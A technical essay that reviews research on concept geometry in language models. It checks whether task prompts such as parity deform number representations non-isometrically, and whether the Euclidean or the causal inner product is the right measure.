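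The derivation works equally well with this inner product, provided one uses it throughout, for the lengths, the angles and the Gram–Schmidt step.

Zhang and colleagues also say that the ellipsoid of normalised activations becomes a perfect sphere under the weighted inner product, but this requires weights of $1/g_k^2$, not $g_k^2$. The ellipsoid consists of vectors after the gains, so the weights must undo the gains to make the lengths equal. With gains of 2 and 1, the points $(\sqrt2, 0)$ and $(0, \sqrt2)$ on the sphere become $(2\sqrt2, 0)$ and $(0, \sqrt2)$, whose squared lengths are 8 and 2. Weights of 1/4 and 1 make both squared lengths 2, whereas weights of 4 and 1 make them 32 and 2. The slip doesn't affect the rotation formula, which depends only on directions. Zhang and colleagues don't mention the weights when they describe how they extracted the innovation directions from the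 model, so their measurements appear to use the ordinary inner product on activations before the gains.

### The formula for the new similarity

The cosine between two concepts after the task prompt is the inner product of their new directions. Multiplying out gives

$$S_{new} = \cos\alpha_i\cos\alpha_j\,S_{base} + \cos\alpha_i\sin\alpha_j\,C_{ij} + \sin\alpha_i\cos\alpha_j\,C_{ji} + \sin\alpha_i\sin\alpha_j\,U_{sim}.$$

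The term in $S_{base}$ is what survives of the original similarity. It shrinks as the concepts turn away from their original directions.

The two middle terms contain $C_{ij} = \langle\hat x_i, \hat u_j\rangle$, which measures how much the push on concept $j$ points towards concept $i$'s original position, and $C_{ji}$, the same measure with the concepts exchanged. Zhang and colleagues call this quantity "topological preservation". They reason that positive values keep related concepts connected and prevent "semantic collapse", their term for the loss of the original structure.

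A positive $C_{ij}$ raises the new similarity but doesn't necessarily preserve the old one, and it can even collapse two concepts into one. For example, concept 1 at (1, 0, 0) and concept 2 at (0.8, 0.6, 0) have a cosine of 0.8. If concept 1 stays fixed and concept 2 moves by 0.75 in the direction (0.6, −0.8, 0), which is at right angles to concept 2's original vector, then $C_{12}$ is 0.6 and concept 2 ends up at (1.25, 0, 0). The two concepts now point in the same direction, so their cosine is 1 and they are identical after normalisation.

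The last term contains $U_{sim} = \langle\hat u_i, \hat u_j\rangle$, the cosine between the two innovation directions. It is 1 if the prompt pushes both concepts in the same new direction, 0 if the new directions are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Zhang and colleagues call it "specific divergence", although higher values mean less divergence.

The formula is simplest when both $C$ terms are zero and both concepts turn through the same angle $\alpha$. Then

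$$S_{new} = \cos^2\!\alpha\;S_{base} + \sin^2\!\alpha\;U_{sim},$$

which is a weighted average of $S_{base}$ and $U_{sim}$. The similarity stays the same exactly when $U_{sim} = S_{base}$, and Zhang and colleagues use this equality as their baseline for an isometric change. When the $C$ terms are positive, a lower $U_{sim}$ is enough to keep the similarity constant, so a value below the baseline doesn't by itself mean that the concepts have moved apart.

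### A worked example

In this example, the two concepts are again (1, 0, 0) and (0.8, 0.6, 0), with $S_{base} = 0.8$. The third axis stands for parity, and each concept gets a push of 0.75 along it. Each concept has length 1 and is at right angles to its push, so $\omega = 0.75$, $N = 1.25$, $\cos\alpha = 0.8$ and $\sin\alpha = 0.6$ for both. Each push is also at right angles to the other concept, so both $C$ terms are zero.

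Suppose the concepts belong to different classes and the pushes have opposite signs. Then $U_{sim} = -1$, and the formula gives

$$S_{new} = 0.64 \times 0.8 - 0.36 = 0.152.$$

We can check this from the new positions, which are (1, 0, 0.75) and (0.8, 0.6, −0.75). Their inner product is 0.8 − 0.5625 = 0.2375 and both have length 1.25, so the cosine is 0.2375/1.5625 = 0.152.

If the concepts belong to the same class and the pushes have the same sign, $U_{sim} = 1$ and

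$$S_{new} = 0.64 \times 0.8 + 0.36 = 0.872.$$

The new positions are now (1, 0, 0.75) and (0.8, 0.6, 0.75), with an inner product of 1.3625, and 1.3625/1.5625 is again 0.872.

The opposite pushes deform the geometry, as the argument from discrete classes requires. The two concepts start 0.63 apart, and an isometry would preserve that distance, so the gap between them along any axis could not exceed 0.63. After the pushes and normalisation, their parity coordinates are 0.6 and −0.6, a gap of 1.2.

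The equal pushes are a translation, so the distance stays at 0.63 while the cosine rises from 0.8 to 0.872. Normalising the vectors then reduces the distance to 0.51. If these were the only two concepts, subtracting the average displacement would cancel the equal pushes completely and leave the opposite pushes unchanged.

Zhang and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion from the formula that "the model cannot add new features without paying a geometric cost". Adding a fourth axis to the example shows that this doesn't follow. If the concepts start at (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) and are pushed by 0.75 times (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0.8, 0.6), each push copies the concept's original direction into the two unused axes. $U_{sim}$ is then 0.8 and the $C$ terms are zero, so $S_{new}$ is 0.64 × 0.8 + 0.36 × 0.8 = 0.8. Both concepts have turned by 37 degrees into new dimensions, but their cosine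 hasn't changed. A prompt can therefore add new components to the activations without changing the geometry if the pushes repeat the original arrangement. The geometry changes only when the pushes have to follow some other pattern, as they would if the model sorted neighbouring numbers into opposite classes.

### The five hypotheses

Zhang and colleagues base one hypothesis on a further piece of algebra. Let $p_i = \langle v_i, \hat x_i\rangle$ be the part of the push along the original direction and $q_i$ the length of the remainder. Substituting the definition of $\hat u_i$ into $U_{sim}$ gives

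$$U_{sim} = \lambda\,S_{base} + k, \qquad \lambda = \frac{p_i p_j}{q_i q_j}, \qquad k = \frac{\langle v_i, \hat u_j\rangle}{q_i} - \frac{p_i\,\langle \hat x_i, v_j\rangle}{q_i q_j}.$$

They describe this as a mathematical proof that $U_{sim}$ depends linearly on $S_{base}$. The equation is correct, but its slope $\lambda$ and intercept $k$ are different for every pair of concepts. Suppose a prompt pushes every concept by (2, 1). For the concepts (3, 4) and (4, 3), the slope is 11 and the intercept is −9.6. For (3, 4) and (1, 0), the slope is 4 and the intercept is −3. The equation therefore doesn't predict that the pairs will fall along a line, and evidence of any correlation between $S_{base}$ and $U_{sim}$ across pairs has to come from experiment.

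| Hypothesis | In plain words | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | The push on one concept points partly towards the original positions of the others. | $C_{ij} > 0$ |
| H2 | A task pushes concepts in more similar directions if they were more similar to start with. | $U_{sim}$ rises with $S_{base}$ |
| H3 | In classification tasks, concepts in the same class receive more similar pushes than concepts in different classes. | The intercept $k$ is lower for cross-class pairs than for same-class pairs |
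| H4 | Concepts in different classes receive opposing pushes. | $U_{sim} < 0$ for cross-class pairs |
| H5 | Classification depends on these differences between the pushes. | Erasing them mixes the $U_{sim}$ values of the two kinds of pair, and accuracy falls sharply |

All five predict a sign or an order, but not a size. None of them is about $S_{new}$ or the distance between two concepts, so even if all five were true, one would still have to calculate how the distances had changed to complete the case against isometry.

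H2 and H4 conflict for neighbours such as 2 and 3. H2 predicts similar pushes because their initial similarity is high, while H4 predicts opposite pushes because their classes differ. H3 offers a way to combine the two hypotheses. On a plot of $U_{sim}$ against $S_{base}$, cross-class pairs would then form a separate rising band below the band for same-class pairs. Zhang and colleagues report this pattern for parity, where $U_{sim}$ averages 0.58 within classes and −0.24 between them.

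The two bands don't fit easily with the argument from discrete classes. If $U_{sim}$ rises with $S_{base}$ among cross-class pairs, the least opposed pushes apply to the most similar pairs, such as 2 and 3, which, according to the argument, most need to be separated. The $C$ terms and the angles also affect the new similarity, so this pattern doesn't contradict the argument, but it does suggest that the model doesn't treat nearest neighbours specially. A single push that depended only on parity would give all odd numbers one displacement and all even numbers another.

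H4 is also a weaker prediction than it seems, because subtracting the average helps produce the predicted result. When two classes are the same size, their average specific displacements are always equal and opposite, unless both are zero. Any difference between the classes, however small, therefore produces opposing pushes on average.

*An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models* (2026) provides independent support for the idea behind H3. It used lists of words that share a hidden concept and compared the displacements that different lists caused. Across the models tested, the displacements were more alike when two lists had the same hidden concept than when they had different ones, even though the lists had no words in common. However, this result doesn't establish that distances change, and it concerns the similarity of displacements caused by different contexts,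 while H3 concerns the effect of one task on different numbers.

H5 is the only causal hypothesis. Zhang and colleagues test it by subtracting the specific displacement while the model runs and report that parity accuracy drops from 100% to 38.57%.

### Topology and geometry

Zhang and colleagues describe a change in distances and angles as a "topological distortion" that tears concepts apart. In mathematics, topology is the study of properties that survive any amount of stretching and bending, such as the number of separate pieces or loops in a shape. Stretching the parity axis tenfold changes many distances but none of these properties. The paper does not measure any of them. $S_{base}$, $C_{ij}$ and $U_{sim}$ are all cosines, and the remaining geometric statistic is the correlation between two of them.

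David and Fomin (2026), in *Context Is King*, tested whether context can change the topology as well as the distances. They put a rule into the prompt, such as a scrambled order for the days of the week. They recorded activations at the last token of the prompt, averaged them over different questions to get one point for each day, and subtracted the mean of the seven points before calculating cosines. These cosines stay the same under any similarity map, so a change in them means that context has done more than shift, rotate or rescale the arrangement.

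In Gemma-31B, the cosines changed a great deal. When the prompt kept the normal order, the distances between the days had a rank correlation of 0.87 with that order and −0.10 with the scrambled one. When the prompt imposed the scrambled order, the correlations were −0.04 with the normal order and 0.84 with the scrambled one. This is stronger evidence of deformation than a negative $U_{sim}$ because it comes from the distances themselves.

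This result doesn't settle the question about parity. The prompt explicitly listed each day's new neighbours, whereas a parity prompt gives no information about how 2 relates to 3. The result also depended on where the activations were measured, since they still followed the normal order at the token for the day itself. The smaller Qwen-9B mostly kept the normal order, with a correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.10 for the scrambled order.

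David and Fomin used persistent homology to test topology directly. This method links all points that are closer than some threshold, gradually raises the threshold, and records how long each loop in the network lasts. They used everyday nouns with no natural order and stated a rule that arranged them in either a cycle or a branching tree. In Gemma-31B, the longest-lasting loop for the cycle persisted 11.5 times as long as the longest-lasting loop among random points, compared with 2.0 times for the tree. The tree result was less clear in Qwen-27B, at 4.7 times. David and Fomin treat the test only as a check on their main analysis, because sets of 7 to 12 points produce very few loops to compare.

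## The view that the answer depends on the inner product

Nearly every distance and cosine reported so far uses the Euclidean inner product. Some researchers question whether anything in a language model singles out that inner product. If nothing does, a finding that a parity prompt moves 3 farther from 2 partly reflects the choice of inner product, and a different choice could reverse it.

### What the softmax leaves open

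A model predicts the next word from a final activation $h$ and a set of unembedding vectors, with one vector $\gamma(y)$ for each word $y$ in its vocabulary. The score of a word is $h^\top\gamma(y)$, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities:

$$P(y \mid h) = \frac{\exp(h^\top\gamma(y))}{\sum_{y'}\exp(h^\top\gamma(y'))}.$$

Park and colleagues observe that many different sets of vectors give exactly the same probabilities. Multiply every activation by an invertible matrix $A$, multiply every unembedding vector by the inverse transpose of $A$, and add any fixed vector $\beta$ to all the unembedding vectors. The score becomes

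$$(Ah)^\top\big(A^{-\top}\gamma(y)+\beta\big) = h^\top\gamma(y) + h^\top A^\top\beta.$$

The extra term is the same for every word, so it cancels in the softmax. The training objective depends on the vectors only through the softmax probabilities, so it has the same value for every $A$. But the distance between two activations changes from $\|h_1-h_2\|$ to $\|A(h_1-h_2)\|$.

For example, a model might have a vocabulary of only two words, "odd" at (0, 5) and "even" at (0, −5), and final activations of (2, −0.5), (3, 0.5) and (4, −0.5) for the numbers 2, 3 and 4. For 3, "odd" scores 2.5 and "even" scores −2.5, so the model answers "odd" with a probability of 99.3%. If we multiply the second coordinate of every activation by ten and divide the second coordinate of both words by ten, all the scores stay the same. However, the distance from 2 to 3 rises from 1.41 to 10.05, while the distance from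 2 to 4 remains 2. The nearest neighbour of 2 therefore changes from 3 to 4, even though we can't distinguish the two versions by their outputs.

### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues respond by adding a principle that doesn't follow from the softmax. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely without the other. Language and gender are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations, but English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not. A causal inner product is any inner product that makes the directions of separable concepts orthogonal.

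Finding one directly would require the directions of a very large number of concepts, so they use a statistical assumption instead. If we draw a word at random from the vocabulary and learn that it is French, this tells us almost nothing about whether it refers to a man or a woman. From this they derive a relation between the causal inner product and the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, $\text{Cov}(\gamma)$. The relation still leaves $d$ free parameters in a space of $d$ dimensions. Park and colleagues say that they have no principle for setting these, and they take the simplest option:

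$$\langle a, b\rangle_C = a^\top\,\text{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\,b.$$

This is equivalent to multiplying the unembedding vectors by $\text{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1/2}$, which whitens them so that they vary equally in all directions across the vocabulary, and then using the ordinary Euclidean inner product.

The formula applies to unembedding vectors. Activations transform in the opposite way, so the matching distance between two activations uses the covariance itself and not its inverse:

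$$\|h_1-h_2\|_C^2 = (h_1-h_2)^\top\,\text{Cov}(\gamma)\,(h_1-h_2) = \text{Var}_y\big[(h_1-h_2)^\top\gamma(y)\big].$$

The right-hand side is the variance, over words drawn at random from the vocabulary, of the difference between the scores that $h_1$ and $h_2$ give to a word. Two activations are therefore far apart if they rank the vocabulary very differently. In the two-word example, the distance from 2 to 3 is 5 both before and after the stretch, and the distance from 2 to 4 is 0 because they give both words the same scores. (With a real vocabulary, the covariance is normally invertible and two different activations can't be at distance 0.)

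Park and colleagues tested the causal inner product on LLaMA-2-7B with 27 concepts, such as male-to-female, singular-to-plural and French-to-Spanish. They estimated each concept's direction by averaging the differences between pairs of words. Most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal, and most exceptions were between related concepts, such as the ten that concern verbs. To their surprise, the Euclidean inner product also worked fairly well in this model. They suggest that initialisation or some other side effect of training may spread the unembedding vectors evenly. But under the Euclidean inner product, the frequent-to-infrequent direction overlapped heavily with many unrelated concepts, and English-to-French did not appear related to French-to-German. In Gemma-2B, the Euclidean inner product did not capture meaning at all, while the causal inner product still worked.

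They also used the inner product to change the model's output. The theory implies that adding $\text{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\bar\gamma_W$ to an activation should change concept $W$ without changing concepts separable from it, where $\bar\gamma_W$ is the unembedding direction of $W$. After "Long live the", adding the male-to-female vector made "queen" the most likely next word instead of "king". Across a set of similar prompts, the vector raised the score of "queen" relative to "king" but not that of "King" relative to "king".

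### The whitening objection

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025) that the orthogonality has little to do with concepts. They criticise both the original work and Park's later extension of it to hierarchies, in which the step from "animal" to "mammal" should be orthogonal to the direction for "animal".

They argue that if a model has at least as many dimensions as words, whitening can make all the word vectors exactly orthogonal, and any invented hierarchy will then pass the test. In their example, the vocabulary is the letters a to f. They call a, b and c "bleggs", and a alone a "lant". If the whitened vectors are $e_a$ to $e_f$, each of length 1, the average blegg is $m = (e_a+e_b+e_c)/3$. Then $e_a^\top m = 1/3$ and $m^\top m = 1/3$, so the step from blegg to lant, $e_a - m$, is orthogonal to $m$. The same would be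 true of a random unembedding matrix.

Real models have far more words than dimensions, so whitening can't make all the vectors orthogonal, but it can get close because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal. The inner product of two random unit vectors is a sum of $d$ products, each with mean 0 and variance $1/d^2$. The sum therefore has mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt d$, or about 0.022 in Gemma-2B, which has 2,048 dimensions. A small inner product between two concepts is evidence of structure only if it is clearly smaller than expected by chance.

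Golechha and colleagues ran three tests with the code from the hierarchy paper. In the first, which used words for emotions, words for joy clustered around zero along a sadness direction, although one would expect them to lie on the negative side. Next they made up categories from about a hundred unrelated words each ("toaster", "penguin", "jelly") and got the same orthogonality as for animals. Finally, they replaced the trained unembedding matrix with a random one and got the same geometry.

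Replying to an early version of the objection, Park agreed that the original experiments lacked baselines and added some. In one, he replaced each concept's parent with a random one. The step from parent to child was then no longer orthogonal to the parent, which he took as evidence that high dimensionality can't explain the result. Lee and colleagues are not persuaded. If "mammal" and a random parent $r$ are nearly orthogonal, the inner product of $v_{\text{mammal}} - r$ with $r$ is close to $-\|r\|^2$, so the step can't be orthogonal to the parent. For vectors of equal length, the cosine between the step and the parent would be about −0.71 whatever the words mean.

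The objection seriously weakens the evidence from orthogonality. It also offers a simple explanation of the Gemma result, since whitening removes the directions that the unembedding vectors share and so makes most pairs of concepts look unrelated. It does less to explain the overlaps that remain after whitening. Some of the overlap among verbs may come from shared words, because "accept" to "accepts" and "accept" to "accepted" both subtract the vector for "accept", and two such differences have a cosine of about 0.5 even if all the vectors are random. But shared words would also have raised the Euclidean overlap between English-to-French and French-to-German, which was low. The objection also does not explain the change from "king" to "queen".

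Evidence also suggests that some of the geometry of hierarchies is real. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, start from the fact that words close together in a taxonomy tend to appear together in text. They prove that simple word embeddings should then separate broad branches, such as plants and animals, along the directions of greatest variance, and finer branches along later ones. They found this order in word embeddings and in Gemma-2B's unembedding vectors, and random vectors would not produce it. But they attribute this order to word statistics, and their explanation doesn't require exactly orthogonal concepts, so the result gives no special support to the causal inner product.

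Other studies disagree about whether whitening helps. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) compared the positions of words along various directions with human ratings, and whitening made the agreement worse. Many of the directions had cosines of 0.1 to 0.3 with each other, and the paper attributes the decline to the fact that whitening removes overlaps that are also present in human judgements. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) used a method that breaks the unembedding vectors down into interpretable features, and reports that the features had no coherent meaning without whitening. The best inner product may therefore depend on what it is used for.

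### A test across languages

Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, tested whether the causal inner product helps to carry a concept from one language to another. For each language, they computed a matrix $\Sigma$ by averaging $\gamma\gamma^\top$ over the unembedding vectors $\gamma$ of that language's tokens and adding a small multiple of the identity to keep $\Sigma$ invertible. They whitened both languages' vectors, fitted a rotation from one language to the other, and reversed the whitening in the target language. As a control, they repeated the procedure with matrices that had the same eigenvalues (the amounts of variance) but random eigenvectors (the directions of that variance).

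Over 17 models and four language pairs, the real matrices beat a plain rotation in 50.3% of cases and the random ones in 51.0%, a difference well within chance ($p = 0.95$). Acharya and colleagues conclude that the specific directions of the causal inner product make no measurable contribution. This is weaker evidence against the inner product than it seems, because neither version did better than no whitening, so there was no benefit for the directions to explain. The matrix was also computed without subtracting the mean, unlike Park and colleagues' covariance, so adding the same vector to every unembedding vector changes the matrix but not the model's outputs. And if the concept vectors were differences between activations, as they are in most of the paper, the procedure should use $\Sigma^{1/2}$ instead of $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, because of the duality between activations and unembedding vectors.

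Acharya and colleagues' other main finding fits Park and colleagues' theory better. Differences between activations lay mostly in directions where the unembedding vectors vary little, whereas differences between unembedding vectors lay more in directions where those vectors vary a lot. Acharya and colleagues suggest that the model moves concepts away from directions that carry grammar. But we would expect such a contrast from the formula $\text{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\bar\gamma_W$ alone, because the inverse covariance gives low-variance components more relative weight. For example, if the variances are 4 and 1, an unembedding direction of (1, 1) corresponds to an activation direction of (0.25, 1).

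In the same measurements, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix was between about 2,600 and 284,000 times the smallest, depending on the model. If the matrix or its inverse defines the inner product, two displacements of equal Euclidean length can therefore differ in length by a factor of 50 in one model and over 500 in another.

### A family of claims

Yao and colleagues argue more generally that a claim about representations is incomplete until it specifies which transformations only change the description. These transformations form a group, meaning that combining or undoing them always gives another transformation in the set. The linear representation hypothesis is then a family of claims, each tied to its own group. A claim that still holds under a larger group is stronger because it depends less on arbitrary choices.

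The table lists common measurements. For each one, it gives the largest of the three groups defined earlier (affine maps, similarity maps and isometries) that leaves its value unchanged.

| Group | Quantities that it leaves unchanged |
|---|---|
| Affine maps | number of dimensions the activations occupy; dimension of the overlap between two subspaces; correlations from canonical correlation analysis (CCA) |
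| Similarity maps | cosines and angles between directions; angles between subspaces; which neighbours are nearest; linear CKA, a score for comparing two sets of activations |
| Isometries | distances and lengths; size of an intervention; Procrustes distance; reconstruction error |

An analysis with several steps is only as general as its most demanding step, unless one can show that a later step removes the dependence on the inner product. A researcher might estimate a direction by subtracting two means, which requires no inner product, then compare it with another direction by cosine, and then use its length to set the strength of an intervention. The final claim is guaranteed to hold only under isometries. Yao and colleagues also single out SVCCA, which Hu, Niu and Varma used to compare tasks. CCA alone is unaffected by any affine change, but SVCCA first discards the components with the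 least variance, and a strong stretch can change which components those are.

Zhang, Lin and Chen's measures are even more restricted than the cosines in the table, which compare directions. Like $S_{base}$, both $C_{ij}$ and $U_{sim}$ depend on the origin, because the Gram–Schmidt step uses the original activations as reference vectors. Adding the same vector to all the activations under both prompts would leave every displacement unchanged but change all three measures.

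### Residual stream, queries and keys

Some parts of a transformer constrain the inner product less than others. An attention head computes a query $q = W_Q x$ at one position and a key $k = W_K x'$ at another, and $q^\top k$ determines how much attention the first position pays to the second. Replacing $W_Q$ by $\Lambda W_Q$ and $W_K$ by $\Lambda^{-\top}W_K$, for any invertible $\Lambda$, leaves every $q^\top k$ unchanged because the two changes cancel, as they did for the softmax scores. The angle between two keys can therefore take almost any value without affecting what the model computes. Many models also rotate queries and keys according to their position in the text. This restricts the choice of $\Lambda$ but still allows it to stretch each pair of coordinates by its own factor, so angles remain arbitrary.

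One method for saving memory deletes stored keys according to their cosines with other keys. Yao and colleagues point out that it could delete different keys in two models that compute the same function. They propose a distance that avoids this:

$$d(k_1,k_2)^2 = (k_1-k_2)^\top\,\mathbb{E}[qq^\top]\,(k_1-k_2).$$

It is the average squared change in the attention score when one key replaces the other. Like the causal distance between activations, it measures a difference by its effect on the next step of the computation.

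Changing $W_Q$ to $\Lambda W_Q$ leaves the residual stream $x$ unchanged, so it gives no reason to reject angles measured there. RMSNorm also gives the Euclidean inner product a role in the computation, because it divides each vector by its Euclidean length. Rotating the whole stream, with matching changes to the weights, preserves that length, but stretching one direction changes it and generally changes the outputs. After the final RMSNorm, some rescaling is again possible without changing the outputs. For example, doubling one of its gains and halving the matching entry of every unembedding vector changes the angles between final activations but leaves every output the same.

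Yao and colleagues accept that the geometry of a trained model's weights is a fact about that model. But they say that if the geometry differs between sets of weights that compute the same function, it is a property of the weights and of the training run that produced them. A stronger claim requires finding the same geometry across different random seeds and training runs, which researchers rarely do.

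### Whether "non-isometric" has a definite meaning

Whether a map is a rotation depends on the inner product. Turning a plane by 90 degrees sends (1, 0) to (0, 1), which preserves Euclidean length. If the inner product gives the second coordinate a weight of 100, however, the same turn increases the vector's length from 1 to 10. But if a parity prompt shifts every number by the same vector, it preserves distances under every inner product, because the vector from one number to another does not change.

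With 200 numbers and 4,096 dimensions, there is usually an inner product that makes the change from the neutral prompt to the parity prompt an isometry, however much the Euclidean distances have changed. Under each prompt, 199 vectors run from the number 1 to the other numbers. If these 398 vectors are linearly independent, as they normally would be, some inner product gives the parity set exactly the same lengths and angles as the neutral set.

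Whether the parity prompt changes the geometry non-isometrically depends on both the activations and the inner product, which should be chosen for reasons other than the answer it gives. Some changes are non-isometric under any inner product. One is the tenfold stretch of the parity axis, because it sends (0, 1) to ten times itself. Another is any change that makes two distinct activations identical. Establishing such a stretch in a real model would require testing the fitted map on numbers left out of the fit.

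The Euclidean inner product is defensible in the residual stream because of RMSNorm, and the causal inner product is defensible at the last layer because it measures differences in output. Under the causal distance, a change of geometry at the position of the answer would be unsurprising, because numbers with different answers under the neutral prompt can have the same answer under the parity prompt. The question is harder at earlier layers, such as those three-quarters of the way through the model, where Hu, Niu and Varma took most of their measurements. Lee and colleagues stress that the theory behind the causal inner product doesn't extend to those layers.

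## Whether the number experiments show a non-isometric change

Zhang, Lin and Chen ran their experiments on the whole numbers from 1 to 200, written as digits ("7") and as English words ("seven"). They name the model only as Qwen2.5, a family of several sizes. Each number appeared in the neutral prompt and in four others. Three asked whether the number is greater than 100 (magnitude), whether it is odd or even (parity), and whether it is prime (primality). The fourth put the model under social pressure by citing a professor's belief. They kept only the numbers for which the model could answer correctly.

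They took the activations just before the final normalisation, after which the model scores the possible next tokens. From these they calculated each number's specific displacement and innovation direction. The table gives their averages over pairs of numbers. The first two columns show the correlation between $U_{sim}$ and $S_{base}$.

| Prompt | Correlation, same class | Correlation, cross-class | $U_{sim}$, same class | $U_{sim}$, cross-class | $C_{ij}$, same class | $C_{ij}$, cross-class |
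|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.64 | −0.20 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| Parity | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.58 | −0.24 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Primality | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.41 | −0.12 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Social pressure | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.46 |

Zhang and colleagues interpret the table as support for their first four hypotheses. $C_{ij}$ is positive everywhere and similar for pairs within and between classes, so they infer that the model preserves the original structure regardless of class. In the three classification tasks, $U_{sim}$ is positive within classes and negative between them, so they infer that the model creates a boundary by pushing the two classes in opposing directions. They conclude that the change is not isometric.

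The conclusion may well be right for parity, but the signs in the table don't establish it. The checks below are not in the paper and use only its published averages and elementary geometry.

### An isometry with the same signs

If one concept is at (0.6, 0.8) and another, from a different class, is at (−0.6, 0.8), their cosine is 0.28 and they are 1.2 apart. Reflecting the plane across its vertical axis swaps the two concepts but keeps every distance in the plane the same, including the 1.2 between them.

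The displacements are (−1.2, 0) and (1.2, 0), which average zero, so subtracting the average changes nothing. The Gram–Schmidt step gives the innovation directions (−0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, 0.6). Their cosine is

$$U_{sim} = (-0.8)(0.8) + (0.6)(0.6) = -0.28,$$

and both $C_{12}$ and $C_{21}$ are 0.96. A cross-class pair therefore has a negative $U_{sim}$ and a positive $C_{ij}$, as Zhang and colleagues predict for a deformation, although nothing has been deformed.

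An isometry can even reproduce the size of the parity values. Suppose there are 200 vectors of length 1, half representing odd numbers and half even numbers. In each vector, 83% of the squared length lies along a direction that all of them share, 8.4% along a parity axis, and the rest along directions that vary from number to number. Reflecting every vector through the group's average is an isometry, and it gives an average $U_{sim}$ of 0.58 within classes and −0.24 between them.

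However, this isometry gives average $C_{ij}$ values of 0.19 within classes and 0.56 between them, whereas the measured averages for parity are nearly equal. That near-equality is the table's best evidence against isometry, though Zhang and colleagues use it for a different purpose.

If same-class and cross-class pairs both start with an average cosine of 0.65 and every number turns through the same angle, we can use the parity averages in Zhang and colleagues' formula for $S_{new}$ to calculate the new cosines. After a turn of 20 degrees, the average cosine is 0.86 within classes and 0.75 between them. After 45 degrees, it is 0.95 and 0.53. An isometry could not produce either gap if the classes are equal in size and the activations are about equally long.

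For the gap to stay the same size, it would have to be large from the start. Write $g$ for the same-class average of a quantity minus its cross-class average. Setting the new gap equal to the old one in the formula gives

$$g_S = g_U + \frac{2\,g_C}{\tan\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ is the angle of the turn. For parity, $g_U$ is 0.81 and $g_C$ is 0.02, so $g_S$ would have to be at least 0.81 for any turn of less than 90 degrees. Two even numbers would need an average cosine 0.81 higher than an even and an odd number under a prompt that doesn't mention parity. That is hard to believe when Zhang and colleagues report that neighbours such as 2 and 3 have very similar activations under the neutral prompt.

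The calculation makes an isometry implausible for parity but doesn't rule one out, because it relies on averages and assumes the same angle for all numbers. It is less decisive for magnitude, because $C_{ij}$ is higher for cross-class pairs, as in the invented isometry.

### The missing comparison

Zhang and colleagues had the activations from before and after the change of prompt, so they could have compared the distances directly. Their derivation leads to a formula for $S_{new}$, but they don't report $S_{new}$ or plot it against $S_{base}$. If we take the invented starting value of 0.65, a turn of 20 degrees raises the average cosine between odd and even numbers to 0.75, and a turn of 45 degrees lowers it to 0.53. The published averages are compatible with both results, so we can't tell from them whether odd and even numbers moved apart or only came together less than numbers of the same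 parity did.

A simple, direct test would list the distance between each pair of numbers under each prompt and fit the best similarity map, as *The Representational Geometry of Number* did, but report the result for parity separately. A residual no larger than the variation between two wordings of the same prompt would support isometry.

### What subtracting the average does

The negative values of $U_{sim}$ are less informative than they look for a second reason. Subtracting the average favours opposing pushes, and not only when the two classes are the same size. The specific displacements $\delta_i$ add up to zero, so if we split the numbers into any two groups $A$ and $B$, the sum over $B$ is minus the sum over $A$, and

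$$\sum_{i\in A}\sum_{j\in B}\langle \delta_i,\delta_j\rangle = -\Big\|\sum_{i\in A}\delta_i\Big\|^2 \le 0.$$

The average inner product between the groups must be zero or negative however we group the numbers, even if we do it at random.

Neuroscientists have met the same problem in brain scans. Garrido, Vaziri-Pashkam and colleagues simulated the responses of 100 small regions of the brain to faces and houses in *The consequences of subtracting the mean pattern in fMRI multivariate correlation analyses* (2013). The two patterns had a correlation of 0.3, but subtracting their average made it exactly −1, as it always does with two conditions. Garrido and colleagues argue that such negative correlations are not evidence of opposing patterns of activity, although some published studies had interpreted them that way. They add that the subtraction does no harm if the only question is whether one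 can tell the conditions apart.

For the numbers too, we can learn little from the sign of the cross-class average, but the size of the gap between same-class and cross-class pairs is informative. With 200 numbers in randomly chosen groups, subtracting the mean gives an expected inner product between two different numbers of −1/199 of the average squared length, or about −0.005. The gap for parity is far too large to come from this subtraction alone.

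$U_{sim}$ also differs slightly from the quantity in the inequality, because the subtraction is followed by a Gram–Schmidt step and rescaling to length 1. The original directions resemble each other, so removing the parts of the pushes that lie along them can give all the innovation directions a shared component again. This is how both averages can be positive under social pressure.

If the two classes are about equal in size, the averages also show how the innovation directions are made up. Half the sum of the two $U_{sim}$ values is the share of squared length that all the numbers have in common, and half their difference is the share along the axis between the classes. For parity, about 17% is common to all numbers, 41% lies along the axis between odd and even, and the remaining 42% varies within the classes. The class axis accounts for 42% for magnitude and less than 2% under social pressure.

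Shuffling the parity labels would bring both averages close to 0.17, so the gap between 0.58 and −0.24 shows that the pushes on odd and even numbers really do differ. Zhang and colleagues are right about this part of their claim.

The magnitude result is weaker, because a gradual change would look the same as a sharp boundary. Suppose the prompt shifts each number along one new direction in proportion to its size. The average of the numbers from 1 to 200 is 100.5, so subtracting the average shift leaves 99 with a small shift in one direction and 102 with a small shift in the opposite direction. The procedure then scales both to length 1, so their $U_{sim}$ is −1. A boundary appears where the task puts it, even though the shift grows steadily through 100.

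Language models have linear directions for the size of numbers. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) used linear probes on Mistral-7B to recover the logarithm of a number. The probes were almost perfect on simple prompts ($R^2$ above 0.998) but much less accurate on text from scientific papers (0.51). Parity is not confounded with size in this way, because even and odd numbers alternate and no gradual change with size can separate them.

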